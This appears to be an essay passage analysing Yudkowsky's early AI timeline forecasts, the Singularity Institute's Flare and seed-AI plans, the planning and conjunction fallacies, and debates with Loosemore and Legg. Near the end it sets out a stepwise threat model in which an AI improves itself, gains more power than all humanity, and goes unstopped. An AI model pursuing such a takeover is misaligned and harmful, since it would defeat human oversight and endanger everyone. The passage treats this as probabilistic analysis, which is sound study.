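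The quiz results allow a rough estimate of how much wider the range should have been. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that misses 42.6 per cent of the time has to be about 2.9 times as wide to miss only 2 per cent of the time. Stretching 2005–2020 by that factor around its midpoint moves the later date to about 2034 and the earlier date to about 1990, which a forecaster in 2002 could rule out. This is only an illustration, because Yudkowsky never said he was 98 per cent confident in the range, and errors about dates are probably lopsided, with some events arriving much later than predicted. But it suggests that the range should have been decades wider.

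### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster can also be too sure because he reports the probability that comes out of his argument and forgets that the argument may be bad. Suppose X is the claim in question. Its probability has two parts:

P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first part covers the case in which the argument works, and the second covers the case in which it contains a mistake and the forecaster has to fall back on what he would believe without it.

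Take an argument which, if sound, makes it 99 per cent certain that AI will arrive by some date. The forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the argument is sound. Without it, he would give the claim 20 per cent. Then:

P(X) = 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.792 + 0.04 = 0.832

So he should say about 83 per cent. A more decisive argument would hardly raise that figure. Even if the argument, when sound, proved the claim outright, he should say only 84 per cent, because he would still doubt that it was sound. To reach 95 per cent with the original argument, he would need to be about 95 per cent sure that it was sound.

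Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out this formula in their 2010 paper "Probing the Improbable". The paper is about disasters with tiny probabilities, and its main example is the arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth. When probabilities are that small, the second part of the formula can be much larger than the first. Suppose a physicist calculates a risk of one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is, the flawed case contributes one in a million. The real risk is then about a thousand times the calculated one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

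Physicists have made mistakes like this. Yudkowsky mentions the Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen because they had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7. He also mentions Lord Kelvin, who concluded from several independent calculations that the Earth had to be less than 40 million years old. Kelvin's mistake is more worrying for AI forecasters, because several calculations that agree look like strong evidence but can all be wrong.

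The formula also shows what the old 90 per cent claim would have required. Suppose Yudkowsky's argument, if sound, gave a 95 per cent chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and that someone with no argument would spread the probability evenly over a century, which leaves 20 per cent for any twenty years. Yudkowsky would have needed to be about 93 per cent sure that his reasoning was sound to say 90 per cent overall, and by 2008 he could not say where the numbers had come from.

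In "Infinite Certainty", a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that someone who claims 99.99 per cent confidence is claiming to be able to make ten thousand equally secure statements and be wrong about once. Few people could do that even with simple arithmetic. By his own test, 93 per cent confidence that an argument is sound means being able to produce a hundred arguments of similar quality about the future of technology and have only seven fail, and nobody in 2000 had a record close to that.

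One common objection to the formula is that it leads to a regress, since the 80 per cent is also an estimate and might be wrong. This is harmless, because if the forecaster thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 70 or 90 per cent, the average is still 80 and the answer stays at 83. Another common objection, which is harder to meet, is that the fallback figure, P(X | unsound), has no argument behind it almost by definition. That figure matters a good deal, since raising it from 20 to 60 per cent raises the answer in the example from 83 to 91 per cent. Two people who agree entirely about the argument can still disagree about the fallback figure, and the formula doesn't settle their disagreement.

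It applies to sceptics too. If X is the claim that *no* smarter-than-human AI will arrive this century, and a critic has an argument that would make it 99 per cent certain, the same figures lower his confidence to 83 per cent, leaving a 17 per cent chance of something he may have been treating as fantasy. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen made a similar point about both sides. He split the Singularity into three steps, each conditional on the one before. One of them was AI improving itself by "bootstrapping", and he argued that giving this step much less than 10 per cent would take some deep insight into why bootstrapping was impossible. Multiplying the most extreme figures he thought reasonable gave totals from 0.2 per cent to just over 70 per cent, and his more moderate figures gave roughly 1 to 50 per cent. Those limits are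 only his own judgement, but anyone who calls the Singularity "practically certain" or "practically impossible" still has to explain which step they know enough about to justify that confidence.

### What one missed range can prove

No smarter-than-human AI existed by the end of 2020, so Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020 was wrong. How much this counts against him depends on how confident he was in the range, which he never stated.

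If Yudkowsky meant a 90 per cent range, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss it one time in ten. Suppose an overconfident forecaster would miss it four times in ten, roughly as often as the subjects in the quizzes did. A miss is then four times as likely from the overconfident forecaster, so an observer who started at even odds should now be 80 per cent sure that Yudkowsky was overconfident, which is fairly strong but not conclusive. If he meant only 70 per cent, the well-calibrated forecaster would miss three times in ten and the overconfident one still four, so the observer would move from 50 per cent to 57.

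Yudkowsky's other misses do little to show whether he was overconfident. His estimates from 1996 to 2002 were all about the same event, so a single mistake about how hard AI is could have made all of them wrong. Only a score over many separate questions could answer that, and neither he nor his critics on these lists kept one.

The charge of overconfidence therefore rests mostly on the general research. If nearly everybody gives ranges that are too narrow, an observer in 2002 should have suspected that this one was too narrow as well, before anything had gone wrong. But the subjects in those experiments were mostly answering quiz questions. They spent a few moments on egg production or the Boston telephone directory, while Yudkowsky had been thinking about AI for years.

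But the experts in the studies had thought about their subjects for years too. The seven engineers are probably the closest comparison, because they were predicting a single event, but they could work from physical models. The AI forecasters had no such models, nothing like a failed embankment to learn from, and no feedback, which was part of the training that cut misses from 34 per cent to 19. Yudkowsky distinguished between a calculation from a precise and well-confirmed model, such as the odds of a lottery ticket, and an expert's confident opinion. A date for the Singularity given in 2002 was an opinion. He suggested that when an expert says "a million to one" without such a model, something like 20 to 1 is more accurate, though he warned that this was no exact conversion.

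So Yudkowsky's admission of overconfidence seems right. The research gives good reason to think that ranges like 2005–2020 were too narrow, but no reliable way to say by how much. It also doesn't explain why the range was too early, since a range that is merely too narrow could just as well have missed because AI came before 2005. To explain that, a critic needs a separate reason to think that he misjudged the work itself, such as the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar projects usually do.

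## Did they underestimate how hard AI would be?

In June 1999 a reader of Yudkowsky's designs for a smarter-than-human AI asked whether he had started building it. Yudkowsky answered that he had been thinking about that a lot, but first had to make sure there was an internet capable of running it and a programming community capable of coding it. Over the next four years he and the Singularity Institute produced plans for a programming language, several long papers on how to build a mind, and a recruitment page for programmers, but they never released a seed AI.

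Yudkowsky underestimated both how hard it would be to build a general AI and how hard it would be to make one safe, but he has written far more about his mistake about safety.

### A language for programs that rewrite themselves

The Institute launched the Flare programming language on 23 July 2001, with a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) quotes Yudkowsky's reason, that existing programming tools for AI were inadequate.

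In most languages a program is plain text, and much of what the programmer knows about the code is never written down. Flare would store every piece of code as a labelled element in XML, which lets people add labels to an element without disturbing anything around it. LISP, the traditional language for programs that write programs, stores code as lists, where an item's meaning often depends on its position. Inserting an item can therefore change the meaning of those after it.

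The labels were supposed to help a young AI improve its own code. In the Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001), a programmer could mark a function as having no side effects and attach a set of tests. The AI would read the marks, change the function, discard any version that broke the rule, and time the rest. It could start improving code this way long before it was smart enough to understand machine code.

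The foreword to that document is titled "Earth needs Flare", and the Institute expected to use Flare to solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". But in the same document the Institute estimated that nine-tenths of self-improving AI, or maybe 97 per cent, was really cognitive science, which left at most a tenth of the job for Flare to help with.

When the Singularity Institute (2001) announced the Flare project, it was still working on the design and hoped to write the first line of code in late August. It thought Flare would probably not be ready when work on the AI began, and planned to write the prototype in Python if so. The Institute obtained the flare.org address that December, according to Timelines Wiki. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a reposted encyclopedia article, explains that the project then lapsed because the Institute had turned to Friendly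 AI. By 2003 Yudkowsky expected to use Java.

Programmers who read the Flare documents years later had mixed opinions. One liked the idea of basing a language on a searchable store of objects, but thought the full plan would take a small team several lifetimes. Another complained that the documents contained a great deal about how good Flare would be and very few programs written in it. He admitted that much of his low opinion was hindsight, since he knew nobody had finished Flare. New programming languages often fail, and this failure would be weak evidence about the Institute if the other nine-tenths of the work had gone better.

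### Designs for a mind

The other nine-tenths was supposed to come from a series of papers. "Coding a Transhuman AI", which Yudkowsky first put online in 1998, described the parts a seed AI would need and how they would work together. He rewrote it in 2000 and gave the new version as his reason for switching his plan from a worldwide AI industry to a private team, although nobody had tried to run the design it described. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case seed AI turned out to be harder than expected.

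In May 2001 the Institute released a successor, "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (GISAI). That August, in *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) told SL4 what building it would involve. Programmers would first get the separate parts working. They would then try to make the parts produce a single "choreographed" thought, chosen in advance, by debugging the machinery until that thought came out. After that, the AI would have to form its own symbols, combine them into new thoughts, and let one thought set off the next.

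His example of a symbol was "three billiard balls". Programmers would write this symbol by hand, then delete it and put the AI in a simulated world where the idea was obvious and useful, to see if it could form the symbol itself. He expected the general idea of "number" to be extremely difficult. He guessed the AI might learn tic-tac-toe partway through this work, which was only the first of three stages. In the second stage the AI would rewrite itself in machine code, and in the third its skills would rise to human level and beyond.

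None of these milestones had a date, and Yudkowsky said he had left out "whole bunches of stuff", including memory and the senses. Yet he wrote in the same message that he knew how to do a lot of things that should be *sufficient* for a hard takeoff. He worried that some of them might be unnecessary, so that the takeoff would come before the safety work was done. That worry is sensible if the steps he listed were enough for a takeoff, but he seems not to have worried much, at least in this message, that they might not be.

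"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which Yudkowsky had in draft by April 2002, was the most academic version of the design. It divided a mind into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky argued that earlier AI researchers had failed because they kept looking for one key principle, when intelligence needs many specialised parts that depend on each other. He was therefore arguing that AI is harder than other people had thought, but he still believed a small group could build it. The paper appeared in 2007, in a book co-edited by Goertzel. Yudkowsky has since told readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person with the same name, and he calls 2002 and 2003 a doubtful case.

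Yudkowsky described the group he wanted in a 2003 web page, "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer". *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, by the blogger jefftk (2017), quotes several passages from it. Yudkowsky wrote that there might be a limited number of places for "nongeniuses", with very tight competition for them. He was "tempted to say" that a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful, though he would not hold anyone's reckless youth against them. He explained that he had written much of the page to scare people away.

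A machine-learning researcher told jefftk that the page was clearly the work of a crank, and jefftk had at first taken it for a parody. When he asked Yudkowsky about it in 2017, Yudkowsky compared it to an old scientific paper that the field has moved past, a milder judgement than a retraction. The joke about doctorates also had a drawback, because people with doctorates in AI were the most likely to know how earlier projects had gone wrong.

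The Institute never assembled this team to write a seed AI.

### How late do projects usually run?

In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published a set of experiments on the planning fallacy. In the best known, they asked 37 university students to predict when they would hand in the theses they were finishing. The students gave a best guess, and also said how long it would take if everything went as well, or as badly, as it possibly could.

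| Prediction | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual time taken | 55.5 | |

On average, the students took a week longer than their worst-case estimates. In a follow-up study, Buehler and his colleagues asked students for dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 per cent sure of finishing an academic project. Only 13, 19 and 45 per cent of them finished by those dates.

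The researchers also asked people to think aloud while they made their predictions. About three-quarters of the thoughts were about how the work ahead would go, and only 7 per cent were about earlier projects. When the students remembered being late before, they tended to blame something unusual that would not happen again. The optimism disappeared when the experimenters made people connect their past experience to the task in front of them. Observers who predicted when someone else would finish weren't optimistic.

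Yudkowsky knew these results well. He described them in "Planning Fallacy", a 2007 post on Overcoming Bias, and advised readers to ask how long similar projects had taken and to ignore what was special about their own.

His own plans from 2001 partly fit the pattern. They are all about the steps ahead, and he treated the failures of earlier AI projects as the result of mistakes that he would not repeat. The missed date fits too, but the miss was larger than the pattern would suggest. The students took about 1.6 times as long as their best guess. In 2001 the dates the Institute thought most likely, 2008 and 2010, were seven and nine years away. Multiplying those waits by 1.6 gives a date between 2012 and 2016, and the Institute had no such AI by then or later.

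Writing a thesis is a poor model for what the Institute was trying to do. Thousands of students had already written theses, and the people in the experiment knew what a finished one looked like and roughly what they had left to write. The Institute was guessing how long it would take to solve a problem that nobody had ever solved. The planning fallacy can explain why people underestimate how long known tasks will take, but most of the Institute's error probably came from tasks it hadn't foreseen.

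In the Institute's defence, it expected Flare to be late and had Python ready as a substitute. Yudkowsky also abandoned the plan around the end of 2002 and changed what he was trying to do, rather than working towards the date and missing it as the students did. But he abandoned it because he had found out that the job was much bigger than he had thought.

### Can anyone design a mind on paper?

Richard Loosemore thought the whole method was mistaken, however long it took. He argued this on mailing lists and in a 2007 paper, "Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology". In his terms, a system is complex if its overall behaviour has regularities that nobody can derive from the rules its parts follow. A standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Its rules fit in a few lines, but people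 found most of its moving and self-copying patterns by running it and watching, or by long searches.

Loosemore then argued that minds have the ingredients that usually make a system complex. They contain huge numbers of symbols, which change with experience and affect one another in ways that depend on context. He thought it would be surprising if none of a mind's intelligence depended on its parts in a way that can't be derived. If some of it does, a designer can choose parts that all look reasonable and still have no idea whether they will produce a mind. The right parts might not even look reasonable. He therefore proposed staying close to what psychologists know about human thinking, building many variants, and measuring how each one behaves.

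Loosemore thought this explained why AI programs often do well with symbols that people have written for them and then stall when they have to learn their own. Yudkowsky's 2001 milestones include a step where the AI has to do that kind of learning, when the programmers delete "three billiard balls" and wait to see if the AI can get it back. If Loosemore was right, reaching the earlier milestones would have given almost no evidence about whether that step would work.

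Yudkowsky usually replied to arguments of this kind that a designer only has to find one system he can predict, and doesn't have to predict every possible system. Most ways of wiring a billion transistors together would do something nobody could foresee, so chip designers don't use them. The designer also doesn't have to predict everything that system will do. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not foresee its moves, or they would have been as good at chess as it was, but they had excellent reasons to expect it to play towards a win. In 2008 Yudkowsky said the kind of prediction he wanted for a Friendly AI was a precise statement of what "Friendly" meant at the root of the system, plus a mathematical proof that the initial design had this property, so long as the chips worked as intended.

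Neither argument seems decisive. Loosemore had no way to measure how much of intelligence is underivable, so his central step is a plausible guess. Yudkowsky's reply leaves open the possibility that a predictable design for a mind exists, but chips and chess programs don't show that it does, or that a dozen people could find it. Companies that make today's large AI models train them and then test what they can do. This is closer to Loosemore's method than to Yudkowsky's, although the companies have not copied human psychology in the way Loosemore recommended.

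The objection also matters for safety. Building many variants and watching them is a good way to learn how to make a mind, but a terrible way to learn how to make it safe if a single failure could kill everyone. Loosemore's answer was that an AI driven by a utility function, a single formula that scores outcomes, would be too unstable to reach human-level intelligence. He suggested only that a different kind of motivation might be extremely stable.

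### How Yudkowsky changed his mind about safety

In 1997 Yudkowsky didn't think AI safety required separate work, as he recounted in a series of autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias in the autumn of 2008. As a teenager he had reasoned that if there is a correct morality, a superintelligence would be clever enough to discover it and would then act on it, and if there isn't, nothing matters and nobody has lost anything. Either way, he concluded, the AI should be built as fast as possible.

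Both parts of this argument are flawed. A machine could work out what people mean by "right" without having any tendency to do it. And people may care a great deal about their lives and their children even if the universe contains no morality for a superintelligence to find. By his own account, he gave up the argument slowly. Around 2000 he began to think about what the AI should do if there was no morality to discover, which he considered unlikely, and he kept expanding this backup plan.

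In June 2001, the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) analysed how AI psychology might differ from human psychology and which design features would make an AI benevolent. Yudkowsky had accepted by then that people would have to design the benevolence, but he still saw it as one part of a larger engineering plan. In an August message about milestones, he told SL4 that programmers could put most of the book's technical content into a fairly early AI, provided they aimed for the right structure and left the detailed content for later. He also insisted that they finish this work before any hard takeoff began.

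Late in 2002, Yudkowsky asked what his proposals from 1997 would have done if someone had built them, and concluded that they would have killed everyone. In a 2008 post about this, "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", he wrote that he had spent six years carefully not updating his beliefs. He had claimed to account for the risk of a fundamental mistake and had argued that the risk was worth taking, but the possibility had never felt real to him.

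He refused to say "I almost destroyed the world", because that would have flattered him. He also refused to point out that he had no code and so had never come close, because he had fully intended to write some.

He said that he was not ready and did not know how to do this yet. He thought this was very hard to admit among people trying to build general AI. Someone who said "I am trying to work out what I don't know" had very little standing at a conference, while a researcher who had code, or a company that would write code once it had funding, had some. He seems to believe this social pressure did more than any argument to put him in such a hurry.

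He concluded from the episode that he should go no further until he knew positively that the ground was safe, even if rival projects were more careless. He wrote that he was "not being graded on a curve", so being the best available project would not save anybody.

Yudkowsky found the worst mistake of his career before he read the research on the psychology of judgement that he later used to diagnose other people's mistakes. He discovered that research in 2003, and it made him throw out his earlier futurism. This order of events counts somewhat against the idea that studying biases is what protects a thinker from such errors. He did not blame futurists much for not knowing the research, because they were all self-taught and had no standard reading list.

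In 2002 he changed his view of what an AI would do, and in 2003 he gave up his forecasts of when one would arrive.

### What he gave up and what he kept

One unimpressed reader of the 2008 posts asked Yudkowsky how much, in Bayesian terms, his gross past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. It was a good question, because he had been confident but wrong for six years about the most important part of his subject. Other beliefs he had formed in the same way during those years deserved a second look, even if they had not yet proved wrong.

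Yudkowsky had admitted several errors. He now thought that a superintelligence would be deadly by default, that nobody knew how to make one safe, and that finding out would take much deeper theory than he had planned for. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky should have admitted different errors.

But he kept the small team. In December 2002, around the time of his change of mind, he wrote that he would gladly help with research on enhancing human intelligence if anyone could find at least a hundred million dollars a year. Since nobody would, the Institute was working on AI, which he evidently thought it could do for much less. Others in the circle agreed that the team should be small. In *Fwd*, corwin (2005) forwarded to SL4 a comment by Michael Wilson, who favoured a single theorist and doubted the value of a large team for writing the code.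 A later plan from the Institute, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, called for people good enough at mathematics to win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also had to be trustworthy and altruistic, because the fate of humanity might be in their hands.

One reason to use a small group is that, unlike a large one, it can keep AI designs secret if they are dangerous in the wrong hands. But competition winners are not obviously the right people. A former programming olympiad competitor who had gone on to a doctorate objected that skill at small problems does not necessarily carry over to research, where people have to see which direction will be fruitful and build up a body of work over years.

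He also still believed that one decisive piece of theory would make the rest possible. In 2001 that piece was the design of a mind, and by 2011 it was decision theory, the mathematics of choice, for systems that can modify themselves. He told an interviewer that year that he hoped to spend at least a year studying mathematics, finish the theory, implement it and run the AI, "at which point, if all goes well, we Win", though he called this perhaps an idealistic dream. Two years later he was less set on building and running the AI himself. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him telling Holden Karnofsky, who directed large charitable grants, that the project did not have to be in MIRI's basement, but that it had to take the danger far more seriously than any existing AI project.

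Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had made the practical case against this plan in 2008. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. Solving it would also take longer than building the first powerful AI, he thought, so a group that insisted on doing theory first would almost certainly come second, and its work would make no difference. He thought it was better to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it. Yudkowsky answered that "do the right thing" *is* the AI, not a module that someone can add to a finished one. He argued that if most designs are fatal, making a bad one slightly safer achieves nothing.

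Whether Yudkowsky or Legg was right depends a great deal on whether AI would take off suddenly, as Yudkowsky also still believed. If an AI can go from harmless to unstoppable in a few days, its makers get one attempt, and it is reasonable to demand something close to proof of safety before they start. If progress takes years and is shared among many projects, engineers can learn from failures that hurt people without killing everyone, and Legg's gradual improvements are worth having. Yudkowsky had become much more pessimistic about safety in 2002, but as far as his posts show, he had not reconsidered how fast AI would advance. Hanson pressed him on this a few weeks after "The Magnitude of His Own Folly" appeared.

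## Do detailed stories about AI commit the conjunction fallacy?

In May 2006 Bob Seidensticker, a member of SL4, asked Yudkowsky what he thought of Ray Kurzweil's predictions. Yudkowsky answered that Kurzweil was a serious and honest futurist who did his best to justify his predictions. But Yudkowsky's biggest criticism of *The Singularity Is Near* was that it had "far, far too many details to be true".

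To explain what he meant, he pasted in a draft section on the conjunction fallacy from his chapter on cognitive biases. A conjunction is a claim of the form "A and B", and it can't be more probable than A alone, because A is true whenever A and B are both true. People commit the fallacy when they judge the conjunction more probable. If readers of futurism do this, a writer can make a story about AI more convincing by adding details that make it less likely to come true.

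Richard Loosemore replied about two hours later that Yudkowsky had misunderstood both the experiments and the futurists. The argument resumed in August, shortly before Yudkowsky banned Loosemore from the list. Critics have since made a similar charge against Yudkowsky's own warnings about AI, which also seem to depend on several things happening in a row.

### Linda, Poland and the coloured die

Tversky and Kahneman told students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, 85 per cent chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the students had judged probability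 by how closely each description resembled Linda, and called this shortcut the representativeness heuristic.

Yudkowsky's next example was closer to futurism. At a congress on forecasting in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend all diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, even though a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension with or without one. The invasion made the forecast easier to believe because it gave the two countries a reason to break off relations.

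Students did much the same when the researchers asked two groups how likely it was that a flood in North America would drown more than a thousand people. The group asked about a flood caused by an earthquake in California gave a higher probability than the group asked about a flood from any cause.

People made the error even when money was at stake. In another experiment, 125 students chose one of three colour sequences, RGRRR, GRGRRR or GRRRRR, and won $25 if it turned up during twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The second sequence looks most like the die because it has the highest proportion of greens, and 65 per cent of the students bet on it. But GRGRRR is RGRRR with a green in front, so anyone who won with the longer sequence would also have won with the shorter one. The shorter one has about a 12 per cent chance of turning up in twenty rolls, and the longer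 one about 8 per cent. When the researchers explained this, 76 per cent of the people they asked agreed and switched.

Yudkowsky also saw the fallacy in arguments that there is nothing to worry about. For example, someone may argue that nanotechnology is safe because a United Nations commission will develop it first, stop it from spreading, and keep control until engineers have built a complete defence. This argument fails if any one of those steps fails.

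### Can a book have too many details to be true?

Yudkowsky compared two of Kurzweil's ideas with less specific versions of them. Someone creating AI by any means is more probable than someone creating it by reverse-engineering the human brain. Similarly, smarter-than-human intelligence arriving by any means is more probable than it arriving through people merging with their machines and slowly replacing most of their biological brains.

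Both comparisons are correct, but he saw a problem with the criticism himself. He wrote that he ought to pick one of Kurzweil's details and argue at length that it was wrong, because otherwise "you might as well say the same about a detailed physics textbook". He had picked these details because he thought they were improbable, but he thought the predictions they supported were probable, at least when stated vaguely.

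To damage Kurzweil's main forecast, a critic has to show that it depends on the doubtful details, and this criticism does not. Suppose a textbook makes a thousand independent claims, each 99.9 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the book probably contains a mistake, but that is no reason to conclude that it is wrong about gravity. If "too many details to be true" means that something in a book is false, it applies to nearly every long book.

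In "Burdensome Details", a 2007 post on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky told readers to break a story into its details and ask how anyone knows each one. For example, if a futurist describes a nanotechnological war that begins when China refuses to sign a treaty, readers should ask how he knows it will be China.

The post also explained how to combine improbable claims. In one experiment, 68 per cent of subjects thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut money for local governments than to support unwed mothers. They seemed to be averaging an implausible claim with a plausible one. Yudkowsky suggested measuring each claim's "absurdity" in bits, where each bit halves the probability, and adding the bits up:

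absurdity = −log₂(probability)

If cutting the money has a probability of one in two (1 bit) and supporting unwed mothers has a probability of one in sixteen (4 bits), the probability of both is one in thirty-two (5 bits). This assumes that neither makes the other more likely. Claims about the future of technology often affect each other's probability, and much of the later dispute over AI risk was about these dependencies.

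### What Loosemore objected to

Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, began by arguing that in ordinary conversation, someone who offers a choice between "a bank teller and a feminist" and "a bank teller" seems to mean by the second a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. On that reading, the students' answer was reasonable. Anyone who wanted to ask the strict logical question would have to add that Linda might or might not be a feminist.

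Loosemore realized that this could not explain the flood result, because each group there saw only one version. He suggested instead that the first group may never have thought of earthquakes. They may have tried to remember ordinary floods that had killed a thousand people, failed, and given a low figure. The second group, he suggested, took the link between earthquake and flood for granted and estimated the chance of a deadly earthquake. He admitted that this was only a possible explanation and needed testing.

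Loosemore then turned to Kurzweil. He thought critics should go after a futurist whose prediction strictly requires several things to be true together if the futurist gets the probability wrong. But he thought futurists were often doing something else, such as describing a cluster of trends that could each contribute to a result, or giving several partly independent arguments for it. Nobody can say exactly how far such arguments depend on one another, and he thought it "churlish" to attack people for not multiplying the probabilities properly.

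Finally, Loosemore accused researchers like Yudkowsky of a bias of their own. He argued that someone who believes that good thinking consists of calculating probabilities, and that the human mind is badly designed for it, may not notice evidence that people are doing something cleverer. He thought this could mislead the researchers when they tried to build an AI.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky told Loosemore that the reinterpretation of the Linda question was an old idea, which researchers had "disconfirmed a dozen ways from Tuesday". He said he had been summarising an extensive literature and that Loosemore should read it.

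By August, Loosemore had tried the die problem himself and, like most of the students, had bet on GRGRRR. He explained that he had been in a hurry and had noticed the proportions of green and red but not that the first sequence was shorter. Yudkowsky replied that this was the standard finding with its standard explanation, since judging the sequences by their proportions is judging by representativeness. He added that psychologists in the field don't regard such shortcuts as stupid and study the errors to find out how the shortcuts work.

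Loosemore had also named researchers he thought would support him. Yudkowsky looked up two of them, Mike Oaksford and Philip Johnson-Laird, found no papers on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore didn't know the field existed. But the list also included a 2002 work by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. A year earlier, Mellers had served as referee between Kahneman and one of his critics in a set of experiments on the Linda problem. Yudkowsky was right that Loosemore had missed standard results, but he made the experts sound more united than they were.

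Yudkowsky's answer also didn't address Loosemore's best point, which was that even if every Linda experiment was sound, Yudkowsky still had to show that Kurzweil was offering a strict conjunction.

The next day, Loosemore reposted his May argument almost unchanged in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*. Yudkowsky banned him from the list soon afterwards, accusing him of incompetence and of misrepresenting his expertise. Loosemore denied being dishonest. He said Yudkowsky had quoted him out of context and had banned him just after he offered to let an outside expert settle the dispute.

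### What the experiments support

In "Conjunction Controversy", a 2007 post on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky set out the evidence he had earlier told Loosemore to find. Tversky and Kahneman had given the Linda problem to separate groups. Nobody saw both statements, so nobody could have read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist" because of the contrast between them. The groups still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, with an average rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for the bank teller (a lower number means more probable).

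Doctors made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors how likely patients with a given illness were to have various symptoms. On average, 91 per cent ranked the combination of a rare symptom and a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone. The researchers then asked whether they had taken the rare symptom alone to mean that the patient didn't have the common one, and 60 of 62 said they had not.

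Incentives and discussion make the error much less common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement about Linda they would rather bet $10 on, 56 per cent chose the feminist bank teller, down from 85 per cent in the original version. In 2010 Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found that only about a third of students got the problem wrong when they were paid for a correct answer, and fewer still when they could discuss it in pairs or groups of three. These results are encouraging for a community that debated its ideas on a mailing list.

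Gigerenzer thought people would reason better if asked about numbers of people rather than probabilities. In 1999 he and Ralph Hertwig described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement. When the same people answered both questions, the fallacy disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky had already found that asking for numbers worked only if people saw both questions. When separate groups answered, the estimates for feminist bank tellers were still higher than those for bank tellers.

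Hertwig suspected that the effect came from the word "and", which can mean either group, as when you invite "friends and colleagues" to a party. He asked separate groups in Munich about 1,000 women like Linda. They estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", so the effect disappeared with the clearer wording.

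Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with Mellers as referee. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked students to estimate how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description. Each student saw only one of the descriptions in this table:

| Average estimate out of 100 | With one unrelated job to estimate as well | With nothing else | With five other items, ranked first |
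|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| The same, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not asked |

Hertwig expected the two clearer phrases to remove the fallacy, and they did when students had nothing else to estimate. In the other conditions, the fallacy persisted despite the clearer wording. Kahneman suspected that people think more analytically about a single item, and that having other items to compare it with leads them to judge by resemblance again. Mellers and colleagues never agreed on what the results meant. They also gave students a story about a bohemian called James, which produced no conjunction fallacy in the first experiment.

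Yudkowsky was mostly right about the psychology. The fallacy is real, and misreading the question explains only part of it. How often people commit it depends heavily on the wording, what else they are looking at, and the claims involved. John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon found in 1996 that up to 85 per cent of people made the error when an unlikely claim was combined with a likely one, but as few as 10 per cent did when both were unlikely. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil's book mixed improbable details with probable predictions, and its readers meet each claim among many others. That is some reason to expect the fallacy in them, but the experiments did not test readers of long arguments.

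If Loosemore is right that the first group forgot about earthquakes, the two groups' flood estimates are still inconsistent, but the mistake may have been the first group's low figure. A detailed story can bring to mind a cause that people had overlooked, and they should then raise their estimate. Someone who had never considered that AI might come from studying the brain learns something from Kurzweil, even if the particular route he describes is unlikely. So finding a forecast more plausible after its author adds details is not always a fallacy. But the reader also has to raise their estimate for the general claim, so that it stays above their estimate for the detailed one.

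### Steps and routes

Does the argument that AI could destroy humanity have the same fault? Suppose it needs six things to be true. Someone builds an AI as capable as a person; it improves itself far beyond that; it gains more power than everyone else put together; its goals conflict with what people want; nobody stops it; and people never recover. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the total is:

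0.8⁶ = 0.26

Someone who finds every step likely should therefore think the whole story is probably false. A reader could easily miss this, because no single step is hard to believe.

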